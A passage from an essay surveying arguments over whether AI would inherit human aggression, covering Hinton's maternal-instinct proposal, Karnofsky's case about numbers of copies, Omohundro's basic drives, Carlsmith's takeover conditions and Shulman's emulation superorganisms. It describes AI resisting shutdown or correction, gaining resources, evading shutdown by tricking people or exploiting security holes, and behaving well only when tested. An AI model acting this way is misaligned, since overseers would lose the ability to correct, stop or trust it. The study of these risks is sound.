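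Hawkins thinks it unlikely that a machine would accept one request and then ignore the next, or that it could seize enough resources to stop people from intervening. He asks why anyone would design it to behave like that. Byrnes replies that nobody would have to, since a machine still working on the first request may treat the second as an obstacle. He thinks we shouldn't call the problem solvable until someone has a better idea of the solution, though he doesn't say that disaster is certain.

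Byrnes once liked the idea that engineers could avoid all this by building the learner alone and using it to answer questions, but he has become less keen on it. He thinks that to solve hard problems, a system must learn which lines of thought to pursue and which to give up, and that it needs some form of reward to learn this. He also expects that people won't be satisfied with a machine that only answers questions, and the market for AI agents is some evidence that he is right.

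### Machines that learn from evolved minds

Language models have no evolutionary past, as LeCun and Zador say of AI in general. But evolved people wrote the text they learn from, so a model that has never had a rival can still learn how people fight for rank from novels about office politics.

Knowing how jealous people behave is different from being jealous, as Pinker could reply. But developers train the model to act as well as to describe, and its actions draw on the same knowledge. They also cannot use Hawkins's remedy of leaving out the old brain, because a language model has no separate component for drives, and whatever serves as its goals is spread through the same network as its knowledge.

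In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, calls extinction by AI a made-up risk that people believe in because of films. He considers it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow and deciding to wipe us out. The interviewer, Yascha Mounk, raises the worry, which Amodei shares, that models may learn from the same science fiction. If so, the many stories about dangerous AI could make the danger more realistic.

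*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026) also treats machine takeover as a science-fiction trope. It asks readers to replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and notice how much more plausible the story becomes. This is a useful reminder that AI might help against pandemics or asteroids, but how plausible a story sounds is poor evidence of how likely either outcome is.

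### Anthropomorphism in both directions

The *Quillette* psychologist explains the fear of AI as anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. For most of prehistory, an unfamiliar mind nearby usually belonged to a stranger who might attack, so people evolved to be wary of any sign of one. They now feel the same wariness about aliens, which they imagine crossing the galaxy to steal our resources, and about ghosts, which they imagine becoming murderous just because they died.

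Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same diagnosis but reach the opposite conclusion about the danger. Their example is the old pulp magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a beautiful woman. The artist imagined being the monster and found the woman attractive, without asking why a giant insect would be attracted to her. They reject the claim that AIs will turn on us in revenge for unpaid work, because a machine can be highly intelligent without the brain circuits that make people vengeful.

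They also warn against the opposite error of assuming that a machine must behave like our stereotype of one, which they call mechanomorphism. In 1989 the chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because machines lacked intuition and imagination. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in a match in 1997. It searched through enormous numbers of possible moves, and some of the winning ones looked inspired to human players, even though it had no passion for chess or desire to be the best.

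Human chess players call a move aggressive when it threatens several pieces at once. Deep Blue could make such moves without feeling aggressive, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a much more capable AI could harm people in roughly the same way. They expect it to be indifferent to people and to kill them as a side effect or as a means to another goal. If they are right, removing an AI's drive to dominate wouldn't make it safe.

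The charge of anthropomorphism is much weaker when the machine faithfully emulates a human mind, because its makers would have copied human emotions too. Such a mind might well resent unpaid work.

### Pinker's position in 2026

Pinker has kept his central argument but given up some related claims. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling discussions of the threat "unmoored from evolutionary biology" and several other fields. In September 2026 he published an open letter to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20% and had challenged him to a debate. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, reports that he repeated his claim that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable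 language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly.

These admissions weaken part of his earlier reassurance. His distinction between intelligence and motive doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, but he also relied on a forecast. In 2015 he wrote that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been", and that it would be bizarre to think engineers wouldn't build in safeguards as they went along. Faster progress and careless releases leave less time for the trial and error he was counting on.

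Pinker also argued in the letter that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep rising from animals to people to all-knowing machines. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that each generation of GPT models has been better than the last at almost everything, and that one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering. He compared Pinker's position to a 2017 joke paper that argued machines could never be larger than people because "large" can mean tall, wide or heavy.

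Alexander makes the stronger argument in this exchange, but the exchange is about how capable machines will become. Pinker could accept all of Alexander's argument and still ask why a more capable machine would want to rule anyone. He now lists AI agents without adequate constraints among the dangers he takes seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and calls for independent oversight and human control.

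## The case that human likeness would make machines kinder

Evolution gave people a capacity for violence, but also sympathy, a sense of fairness and attachment to one another. Hawkins would leave all of these drives out of a machine. Others would keep the gentler ones, because a machine that had never cared about anyone would have no reason to hold back when harming people was useful.

### A decent person, copied

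The programmer Robert O'Callahan (2013), in *A Tip For The Surivial Of Humanity*, ranks three ways of building a machine with human abilities from safest to riskiest. He thinks copying an existing adult is by far the safest, because the makers would know roughly what they were getting and could choose somebody virtuous. A thoughtful person who cared about humanity before the scan should still care afterwards. He puts raising an emulated infant brain second, because the child would grow up in surroundings nobody would choose for a child. He considers building a mind from scratch the riskiest, because its first owners would probably give it narrow military or corporate goals, and a bug could leave it pursuing one of them until it had killed everyone by accident.

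O'Callahan expects copying to lose some detail, but points out that people with severe disabilities cope without some of their senses or movement and don't go mad. Given the damage a flawed scan could do, this is better evidence that a copy would stay sane than that it would stay kind. He also admits that copying an adult may be much harder than starting from infancy, so the safest method might not arrive first.

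A copied person would also be easier to judge than an unfamiliar kind of mind. People spend their whole lives working out what other people want, and courts, job references and probation all depend on that skill. The family of a scanned woman could talk to her copy and notice if it had become cold. They might be fooled, as people often are, but they would know that humans lie out of greed, pride or fear, whereas nobody would know which motives to look for in an unfamiliar kind of mind.

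### Chalmers on human-based AI

The philosopher David Chalmers makes a more cautious version of this argument in his paper on the singularity, the rapid growth in intelligence that might follow once machines can design better machines. He distinguishes human-based AI, meaning an emulated or enhanced human, from AI designed some other way. Human-based AI would probably have the same basic values as the people it came from, so a world shaped by it would broadly conform to human values. It would probably inherit human faults too, but Chalmers notes that we understand those faults well.

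People and emulations could share basic values and still take different sides. Chalmers gives the example of self-preservation, which might lead emulations to value other emulations more highly than ordinary people do. The differences would grow if designers made many copies of one person or adjusted a copy's values after setting it up.

Even so, Chalmers thinks shared values matter a great deal. If a very powerful system valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, we couldn't expect to survive in the long run. He is unsure we would survive even with a system that valued all conscious or intelligent life, because it might decide that other minds would make better use of the available space and energy.

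Some people hope that a machine would become kind if it became intelligent enough. Chalmers traces this hope to Immanuel Kant, who held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, an explosion of intelligence should bring an explosion of morality. David Hume held that reason doesn't determine what anyone values, which is close to Pinker's view. Chalmers leans towards Hume, though he isn't certain. If Hume was right, a machine's kindness has to come from something other than its intelligence, and one obvious way to make it kind is to copy people who already are.

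Chalmers recommends human-based AI mainly because it serves human self-interest. He thinks the moral case is less clear, since someone might prefer to create an objectively better species. He doubts that the first machines to surpass us will necessarily be human-based. Even machines with good values might fail to pass them on. In an emergency, for example, a machine might have to build a more powerful successor before it had time to get the successor's values right.

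### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI systems should have "maternal instincts", which would give them one human trait without copying a whole person. As Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He doesn't believe companies can keep such a system submissive, because it could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

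In an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton explained that this control depends on how evolution shaped mothers. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones affect her behaviour, being nice to the baby is rewarding, and she genuinely cares what happens to it. Engineers would have to build an equivalent into AI so that it cared more about people than about itself. That care would also have to be unconditional, like that of a mother who wants the best for a child who will never be as clever as she is.

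A superintelligent AI could presumably rewrite its own code to remove its maternal instinct, but Hinton thinks it wouldn't want to. He says most mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instincts, even to stop being bothered by crying, because they know the baby would suffer. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he said at a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026 that a mother may want to sleep while her baby cries but still not want to lose the instinct that gets her up.

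This is a good reason to think that care would last once a machine had it, but the same reasoning applies to any other aim. A machine that cared only about winning at chess would also refuse to have its aim changed, because it would then win fewer games. Engineers would therefore have to get the instinct right before the machine became powerful enough to resist correction.

Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build what he proposes. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" at a talk in Toronto. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that researchers still have no reliable way to make a superintelligent system put human safety first.

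### What his critics answered

Some objections concern what life would be like for people in the baby's position. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and a friend of Hinton's, told Egan that Hinton was framing the problem the wrong way and that nobody should have to give up their dignity or agency. The comparison does have this weakness, since a baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning but can't choose where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. An AI that looked after us like this might keep us safe and well fed while making every important decision itself. Babies also grow up and run their own lives, but people might never catch up with a superintelligent machine.

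Emmett Shear, briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, said at the same conference that developers should build collaborative relationships between people and AI rather than try to instil human values.

In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts*, Yann LeCun described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of what LeCun himself had proposed for years. LeCun would design systems that could act only to complete the objectives people gave them, within built-in limits, the most important being empathy and submission to humans. But Hinton proposed maternal care because he thinks submission will fail, so they agree only about empathy.

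Other critics object to the idea of maternal instinct. TechCentral.ie (2026) calls the metaphor sexist, though not necessarily intentionally so, because it treats care as feminine. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, argues that there may be no such instinct to copy. Many women feel no immediate connection with a new baby, and the bond often develops over time. Hinton could accept this and still look for whatever makes the bond possible, in mothers or anyone else. If parents partly learn to love their children, a machine might also be able to learn to love.

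Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies children, thinks people working on AI alignment should look at everyone who raises children, including grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers. This broader model avoids tying care to motherhood, and it may also help with Li's objection. A good preschool teacher wants the children to manage without her, which is a safer aim for a powerful machine than wanting to be needed.

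### Which social drives to include

Anyone who adopts Hinton's approach has to decide which drives to copy, and even the attractive ones can lead to harm.

| Drive | How it might protect people | How it might harm them |
|---|---|---|
| Parental care | The machine looks after people who can give it nothing in return | It overrules them for their own good and attacks anyone who seems to threaten them |
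| Sympathy | It dislikes causing suffering | It favours the person it is talking to over people it never meets |
| Fairness | It keeps its bargains | It punishes people who it thinks have cheated, or resents its own treatment |
| Group loyalty | It defends humans, if it counts them as its group | It defends other machines against humans |

Care for one's own group can also cause hostility to outsiders. A bear with cubs is more dangerous to hikers than a bear without them, and soldiers often fight out of loyalty to their friends. Building a machine without hatred wouldn't fully solve this, because a machine that loved some people enough might attack others to protect them.

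Hinton's plan depends on some of this protectiveness. He told Zhao that if one AI mother turned against people, only the other AI mothers could control her. They would have to be willing to subdue her, which is proactive aggression, even if in a good cause. Designers would then need to make the machines willing to fight a real threat but unlikely to mistake an ordinary person for one.

They would also have to decide whom the AI should treat as its baby. A company might train its AI to care about its customers, and a government might want one that cared about its citizens. Two such machines could come into conflict over water or electricity without any ill will, much as devoted parents compete for places at a good school. A machine that cared about everyone equally would avoid that problem, but it would still have to settle disputes between people. Hinton acknowledges this difficulty. He compares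 aligning AI with human values to drawing a line parallel to two lines that are at right angles, because people's values conflict. For example, some people think it is justified to bomb a city to kill one terrorist, and others think it is a war crime.

### Kindness needs the right kind of brain

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that the approach underestimates how much of human kindness is already in the brain at birth. A newborn lacks most adult behaviour, but its brain contains a complicated set of drives that affect how the child responds to being raised in a particular way. Some children learn to be kind and others cruel, and the human brain is predisposed to both.

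Suppose a father tells his daughter that she has hurt her brother, and she feels ashamed. His words have this effect only because her brain was already capable of shame. An AI could learn something different from the same words, such as which actions bring a scolding. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that a machine with a different structure and origin would not respond to a human kindergarten as a child does. They regard human empathy as a lucky accident of evolution and think AI is unlikely to repeat it.

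An essay on Edge gives some support to the idea that kindness depends on specific mechanisms. It suggests that human concern for others probably began in ancient brain circuits that made parents look after their young instead of eating or abandoning them. In Byrnes's account of the brain, such circuits would belong to the steering subsystem, so a machine with only the learning subsystem would lack them.

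Yudkowsky and Soares use the Soviet Union as evidence. Its leaders tried to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man", and failed because human nature was less malleable than they thought. The Soviet system had many other problems, so chimpanzees are a better example. People have raised them at home almost like children, but they still grew up to behave like chimpanzees.

The objection hardly affects a faithful emulation, even one raised from infancy. It is much stronger against partial copies of the brain, and against the hope that a good upbringing alone will make a language model good.

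### Kind conduct and stable aims

Defenders of language models can reply that these systems have already learned a good deal of kindness from text. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host suggested to Soares that ChatGPT and Claude seem to be trying to help and mostly succeed. Amodei hopes that good characters in the training text can shape a model, which depends on the same kind of learning.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that imitating a trait is different from having it, just as an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. But drunkenness is a chemical state, and a machine can acquire some other traits by imitating them. A program that imitates chess players well enough is playing chess. Kindness might be more like chess, since someone in hospital whose nurse is patient and honest on every shift has little reason to care what the nurse feels.

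The patient does need the nurse to behave the same way on a bad night when nobody is checking. The disagreement is about whether learned kindness would persist in situations unlike those in training. Soares began his answer on the podcast with an analogy to human evolution. The analogy usually goes that natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having children, but people came to want sex, and later invented contraception. In the same way, a model rewarded for being helpful may end up wanting something that only accompanied helpfulness during training.

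A pleasant manner can also hide a lack of care. Yudkowsky and Soares mention cases in which ChatGPT seemed to encourage mentally unwell people further into psychosis. A caring friend would have stopped agreeing with them, but a system that had learned only to sound supportive might keep agreeing.

Hinton would choose the training text more carefully. He told Zhao that he wouldn't teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, and wouldn't let the child see them before it had a strong moral sense. He thinks better selection would make AI less dangerous but wouldn't solve the whole problem. Yudkowsky and Soares could add that a child develops a moral sense partly because it has a human brain. Researchers can test how much a model's conduct depends on its training text by changing that text.

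It would be harder to find out whether the kindness was stable. In Tenerife, Hinton spoke of a "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests. An AI that could tell when people were testing it might behave well only during the tests, and its makers could mistake this for maternal care.

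## The case that speed, numbers and resources are dangerous without hostility

Machines that were neither cruel nor especially kind might still think faster than people, greatly outnumber them and control more of the resources both need. According to the advantage argument, those differences are dangerous whatever the machines feel about us.

### How much faster a machine could think

The argument usually starts with a comparison in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), which makes it ten million times faster on that measure.

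A processor ticks ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, but a computer wouldn't necessarily think that much faster than a person. In one tick a processor only does something as simple as adding two numbers, whereas a neuron combines signals from thousands of contacts before it fires. A brain's 86 billion neurons also work at the same time. Nobody knows how many ticks software would need to work out what one neuron does next, because that depends on how much detail the emulation needs. If it needed 10,000, a processor could update one neuron 200,000 times a second, a thousand times the neuron's top rate, but running a whole mind at that speed would take 86 billion processors. If each processor handled a thousand neurons, 86 million of them would run the mind at ordinary human speed. A single processor would take nearly three years to produce one second of thought.

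The speed of an emulation would depend mostly on how much hardware somebody was willing to pay for. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. An owner with fixed computing power could therefore run one mind at a thousand times human speed or, if memory were cheap, roughly a thousand minds at normal speed. The single fast mind would be better at a long proof in which every step depends on the last, while the thousand slower ones would do just as well at reading a million documents.

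A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience a year in 8.76 hours. If its operators left at six on Friday evening and came back at nine on Monday morning, it would have had just over seven years to itself. A planning dispute that took a town council six months would last 500 years for the machine.

But the machine would still have to wait for the council. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a report on Anthropic's account of AI that helps to build AI, lists things that faster thinking can't hurry, including the effects of a drug over decades of use and the date of an election. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much such delays limit the overall speedup. If a fraction *f* of a job speeds up by a factor *s* and the rest doesn't, the whole job speeds up by 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*). If a project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting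 for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project slightly less than ten times faster.

Something similar is already happening in software. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job (Kwa 2026). He calculates that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

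These delays are reassuring only as long as people keep them in place. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A company in that position can work faster by reviewing less or letting machines do the reviewing, and the first competitor to do so will gain an advantage. People could lose a lot of control this way without any machine trying to take it.

### How many copies could run

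Holden Karnofsky makes the argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He asks what would happen if AI systems were only about as capable as people, whereas many writers on AI risk imagine a machine far cleverer than any human. He imagines an AI system, developed around 2036, that can do any job a person can do remotely from a computer.

His argument depends on the difference between the cost of training a system and the cost of running it. Training is enormously expensive, but the computers that did it are still there afterwards, and the company can use them to run copies. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10^30 basic operations and that one copy uses 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

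10^30 / (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million.

Karnofsky estimates that there could be several hundred million copies, which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. This estimate depends heavily on its inputs. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing power, for example, there would be about three million, which is still as many as a very large company employs.

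The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or research how to run more copies on the same hardware, and the new copies could do the same. The population might then grow into the billions. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so growth would probably slow wherever it depended on them.

Today's numbers are far smaller. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, although it covers only one platform at one company. Claude took the lead in 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1% in February, but it didn't work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Karnofsky's feedback loop, in which AI helps produce more and better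 AI, may have begun, but people are still part of it.

Even 30,000 agents do far more than people can watch. They made over a billion decisions in August. Anthropic says an automatic monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviews records of the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. Only about 50 of these reach a person.

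### Could people just switch it off?

Karnofsky accepts that people could hinder them by unplugging servers, but he expects a large population of machines to find a way round this. They might pay people to rent property for them, or trick them into it, or exploit security holes so that a company's servers seemed to be doing their normal work. By then machines might also be running much of the economy, so switching them all off would be extremely damaging.

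He gives a similar answer to the objection that machines can't do much without bodies. If a growing population of highly skilled humans, already as large as ours, were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet from another planet, we would worry about them even though they couldn't set foot here.

Others hope that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs had different goals from ours and were willing to work together. But two AIs that were both indifferent to people would have no obvious reason to be allies, since they could still compete for the same power station. Copies of one system are more likely to cooperate, so the danger is greater if one or two companies supply most of the AI.

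Karnofsky assumes that the machines want to overthrow humanity and leaves the reasons for another essay. Such an attack would be proactive aggression. His figures are therefore good evidence of how powerful a population of machines might become, but they are not evidence that a population without hostile aims would hurt anyone.

### How harm could come without malice

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that almost any sufficiently capable system would try to stay in operation, gain resources and prevent anyone from changing its aims, as a means to its other goals. His example was a chess-playing robot. It would win no games while switched off, and more computing power would help it play better, so without careful design it would resist being switched off and try to break into other machines. Omohundro said designers would have to counteract these tendencies, and he did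 not claim that this was impossible.

Real chess programs do not do this, because they consider only moves on the board. An instrumental goal can affect a system's behaviour only if the system takes into account that it runs on a computer, that somebody could switch the computer off and that it could prevent this. A language model's training text covers all of these things, and an agent with internet access has some means of acting on them.

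A machine could also do harm as a side effect of other work. Suppose a very productive group of machines takes cooling water from a river, and the warm water it returns kills the fish. People cause this kind of harm too, but usually slowly enough for somebody to notice, complain and go to court. Machines that planned and built much faster might finish the work before a court could hear the case.

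Machines could also harm people through competitive exclusion, if they got more use out of land and electricity and so outbid people for them. Competitive exclusion is one explanation for the disappearance of the Neanderthals. Wages, property and law may or may not protect people from such competition.

Some people wouldn't mind being displaced peacefully, especially if the machines deserved rights. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected such rights, but he expects that machines able to defeat us would run the world according to whatever goals they happened to have. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* raises the more basic worry that emulations might not be conscious, in which case a world that looked busy and successful would contain nobody to enjoy it.

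### When seeking power would pay

Instrumental goals give a machine some reason to seek power, but it may have stronger reasons not to, just as most people would find more money useful but don't rob banks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has worked out what would have to be true for an AI to rationally decide to try to take over the world.

First, the AI must be able to make plans and carry them out consistently, and it must consider takeover as an option. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. An AI that cares only about fetching coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a year-long takeover. Carlsmith expects developers to build most of these features deliberately, because a good assistant needs them to organise a birthday party or run a company. He is less sure about the long time horizon, which he considers a weak point in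 the older arguments for AI risk.

The AI must also expect to do better by trying than by not trying. In simplified form, let *p* be the chance that a takeover would succeed, *S* the value the AI places on success, *F* the value it places on a failed attempt, and *B* the value of the best alternative that leaves people in charge. Any dislike of lying or killing along the way lowers *S*. Trying pays if

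*p* × *S* + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *B*.

If the AI values success more than failure, this is equivalent to *p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*). The numbers below are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on what the AI wants.

| What the AI is like | *S* | *B* | *F* | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly content with its ordinary work | 100 | 80 | 0 | More than 80% |
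| Gets little of what it wants from ordinary work | 100 | 20 | 0 | More than 20% |
| Gets little from ordinary work and has little to lose | 100 | 20 | 15 | More than about 6% |
| Fairly content, and strongly dislikes the methods it would have to use | 70 | 80 | 0 | Even certain success would not be enough |

Speed, numbers and resources all raise *p*. If *p* is close to 100%, the AI hardly needs to consider failure, and it has reason to take over if doing so offers even slightly more than peaceful work does. Carlsmith illustrates this with a case from Bostrom, in which an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one. The benefit is tiny, but it is enough if the takeover has no downside for the AI.

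Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that takeover would be this easy. If the AI might well fail, whether it tries also depends on how content it is, how much it would mind failing and what it is unwilling to do. The number of possible routes matters as well. If developers trained a very powerful AI never to lie or hack, it could look for another way to take control. But if lying and hacking were the only routes open to it, fairly crude training against them might be enough to prevent a takeover.

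This limits the claim that temperament is secondary. The claim may be nearly true of a machine that could easily defeat everyone. Temperament matters more in a machine with, say, a one in three chance of success, because a contented and scrupulous one would leave us alone, while a dissatisfied one might not. AI systems will probably pass through that intermediate stage before they reach overwhelming power, if they ever do. But Carlsmith's conditions apply only to deliberate takeovers. A machine could ruin a river or outbid people for land without considering whether to rule them.

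### Pinker's objection

Pinker doubts that anyone would build such a machine. He counts balancing goals as part of intelligence, so he thinks a system that pursued one goal at the expense of all others would be stupid. He also thinks only foolish engineers would give an untested system control of anything important.

The first part of the objection conflicts with Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motive. A machine whose only goal is to win chess games has no conflict to balance when it takes over somebody's computer, because the owner's convenience was never one of its goals. We may call this behaviour monstrous, but it would be stupid only if it defeated one of the machine's goals. Giving the machine more goals doesn't necessarily help, because it could weigh cost, speed and reliability sensibly and still give no weight to the people living downstream.

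The second part is stronger. An AI that wrecked its customers' other plans to finish a task would be a bad product, and companies do fix such faults. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the claim that most possible goals would lead a machine to seek power. Most ways of arranging car parts don't produce a working car, but we don't conclude that a factory-built car won't start, because the manufacturer chose an arrangement that works.

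But developers can only correct the behaviour they see, and they see it most easily when it harms the customer. A trading program that enriched its owner at the expense of strangers would seem an excellent product to its owner. Developers also train modern systems without knowing in detail what goals they end up with, so they could build a machine that harms people without choosing to. Pinker now admits that companies have released products more recklessly than he expected.

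### The same human minds on different computers

A new kind of machine would probably differ from us in temperament as well as in speed, numbers or resources, so it is hard to test whether those advantages matter on their own. Brain emulation allows a cleaner comparison, at least in theory. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked whether the technology might be catastrophic and what policies could make it safer. Even though all the minds involved are copies of human minds, the danger depends on the speed of available processors, the order in which researchers make their discoveries, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

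They broadly conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The first emulation might need a whole supercomputer to think at a tenth of human speed. If the price of computing then halved every two years, it would take about 20 years for the same money to buy a thousand times as much thinking. Governments would have two decades to write laws and learn from their mistakes. But if powerful computers were already cheap and plentiful when somebody worked out how to emulate a brain, millions of copies of that mind could be running within weeks.

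Emulation requires scanning, computing power and a working model of neurons, and whichever comes last determines how suddenly it arrives. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom noted that the order also affects how much warning people get. If computing power comes last, people can follow the trend and see emulation coming, but a late breakthrough in modelling could surprise them.

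Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, more tentatively, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, since the initial population of emulations would then be larger. One plausible advantage is that the first emulations would not all be copies of one person.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives a different reason, taken from Bostrom, to expect a gradual change. Emulation is a brute-force method that requires massive investment in recording and scanning equipment, so progress towards it should be slow. This is a good reason to expect the first emulation to arrive late, but a much weaker reason to expect a slow change afterwards, because an emulation can be copied without repeating the scan. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) says that an emulation could also improve itself with more and faster hardware, which a biological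 brain can't readily do.

The safer order now looks unlikely. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected emulation to come in the distant future, if at all, and possibly after artificial general intelligence. By then the world should have far more computing power than it did in 2014, much of it built for other kinds of AI. Contributors to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction forum, also pointed out that a competent AI that already existed could probably hack or enslave an emulated person fairly easily.

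Computer security matters because an emulation needs computing time to run. Eckersley and Sandberg judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over computing time, and much more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. A thief who seized a million computers could use them to run a million workers or soldiers, who could then look for ways into more computers. If defenders can usually prevent such theft, a group of emulations can grow only as fast as it can pay for hardware, and people can see what it is buying.

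The emulated people have the same temperament in all these scenarios. A few slow, expensive copies of a mild-mannered engineer are no threat to anyone, but thousands of stolen copies working for a hostile government might be.

### Copies that work as one body

Large numbers are less dangerous if the individuals disagree with each other, as humans generally do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

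Shulman's argument begins with productivity. People do their best work only some of the time, because they get tired, bored or distracted. An employer could save an emulation when it was most alert, start a fresh copy from that point for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times over for jobs that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach a million copies, each by a different method, then keep the best student and delete the others.

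An ordinary person would try to escape such an arrangement. A member of a superorganism would accept it, either because it regarded the other copies as itself or because it cared more about the cause than about surviving. Shulman thought people like this already exist. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He also suggested that a soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's work.

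Deletion would also keep the group united, because short-lived copies have little time to grow apart. But a copy that exists for an hour can't learn very much. Shulman proposed saving a new version whenever a copy had learned something useful. Each new version might have slightly different values, though, so the group would have to give up some learning or accept some change in its values.

In an unregulated market, superorganisms could do the same work for less and outbid other emulations for computers. Emulations that couldn't pay for computers would cease to exist, even though nobody had attacked them. A country could forbid the practice, but Shulman thought that a country that allowed it could soon dominate the rest, because economies might double every few weeks.

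He also considered a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who want to live. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. Each individual would face a 90% chance of death, so the individuals have a strong reason not to attack. For the superorganisms, losing 90% of their members is no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because they can replace those members as soon as they have new hardware. They would therefore be less afraid of dying, and the threat of retaliation, which has helped to prevent nuclear war between humans, would hardly deter them even if they were no angrier than the other side.

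The same unity could make the world safer. Shulman proposed that two rival powers could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams of copies from each side. The powers would regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that the inspectors couldn't bring home military secrets, and would let them send only short, public messages. Human arms inspectors can't forget what they have seen, which is one reason governments are reluctant to let them in.

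A government could assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman noted that it might use this power to protect a liberal democratic constitution or to create a permanent tyranny. Which it did would depend largely on the values of the people originally copied and of whoever was in charge of the copies. He therefore suggested carefully selecting, testing and cultivating the earliest emulations, before competition became so intense that owners would risk changing their emulations' values or driving them insane for a small gain in output.

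## Whether aggression can be separated from intelligence in brains

Both the inheritance argument and Pinker's reply to it include claims about brains that biologists can test. Engineers could copy human intelligence and leave out the aggression if aggression has its own machinery in the brain, but not if it runs on the same machinery as thought. How separate the two are seems to depend on the kind of aggression. Angry attacks rely heavily on a few small areas deep in the brain, whereas planned attacks draw on abilities that are useful for almost everything else.

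### Starting and stopping attacks in mice

The best evidence comes from the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that also helps to control hunger and mating. Falkner and Lin's review *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* (2014) notes that applying electric current there can make rats, cats and monkeys attack. But the current also excites nerve fibres passing through the region, so this method can't show which cells cause the attacks.

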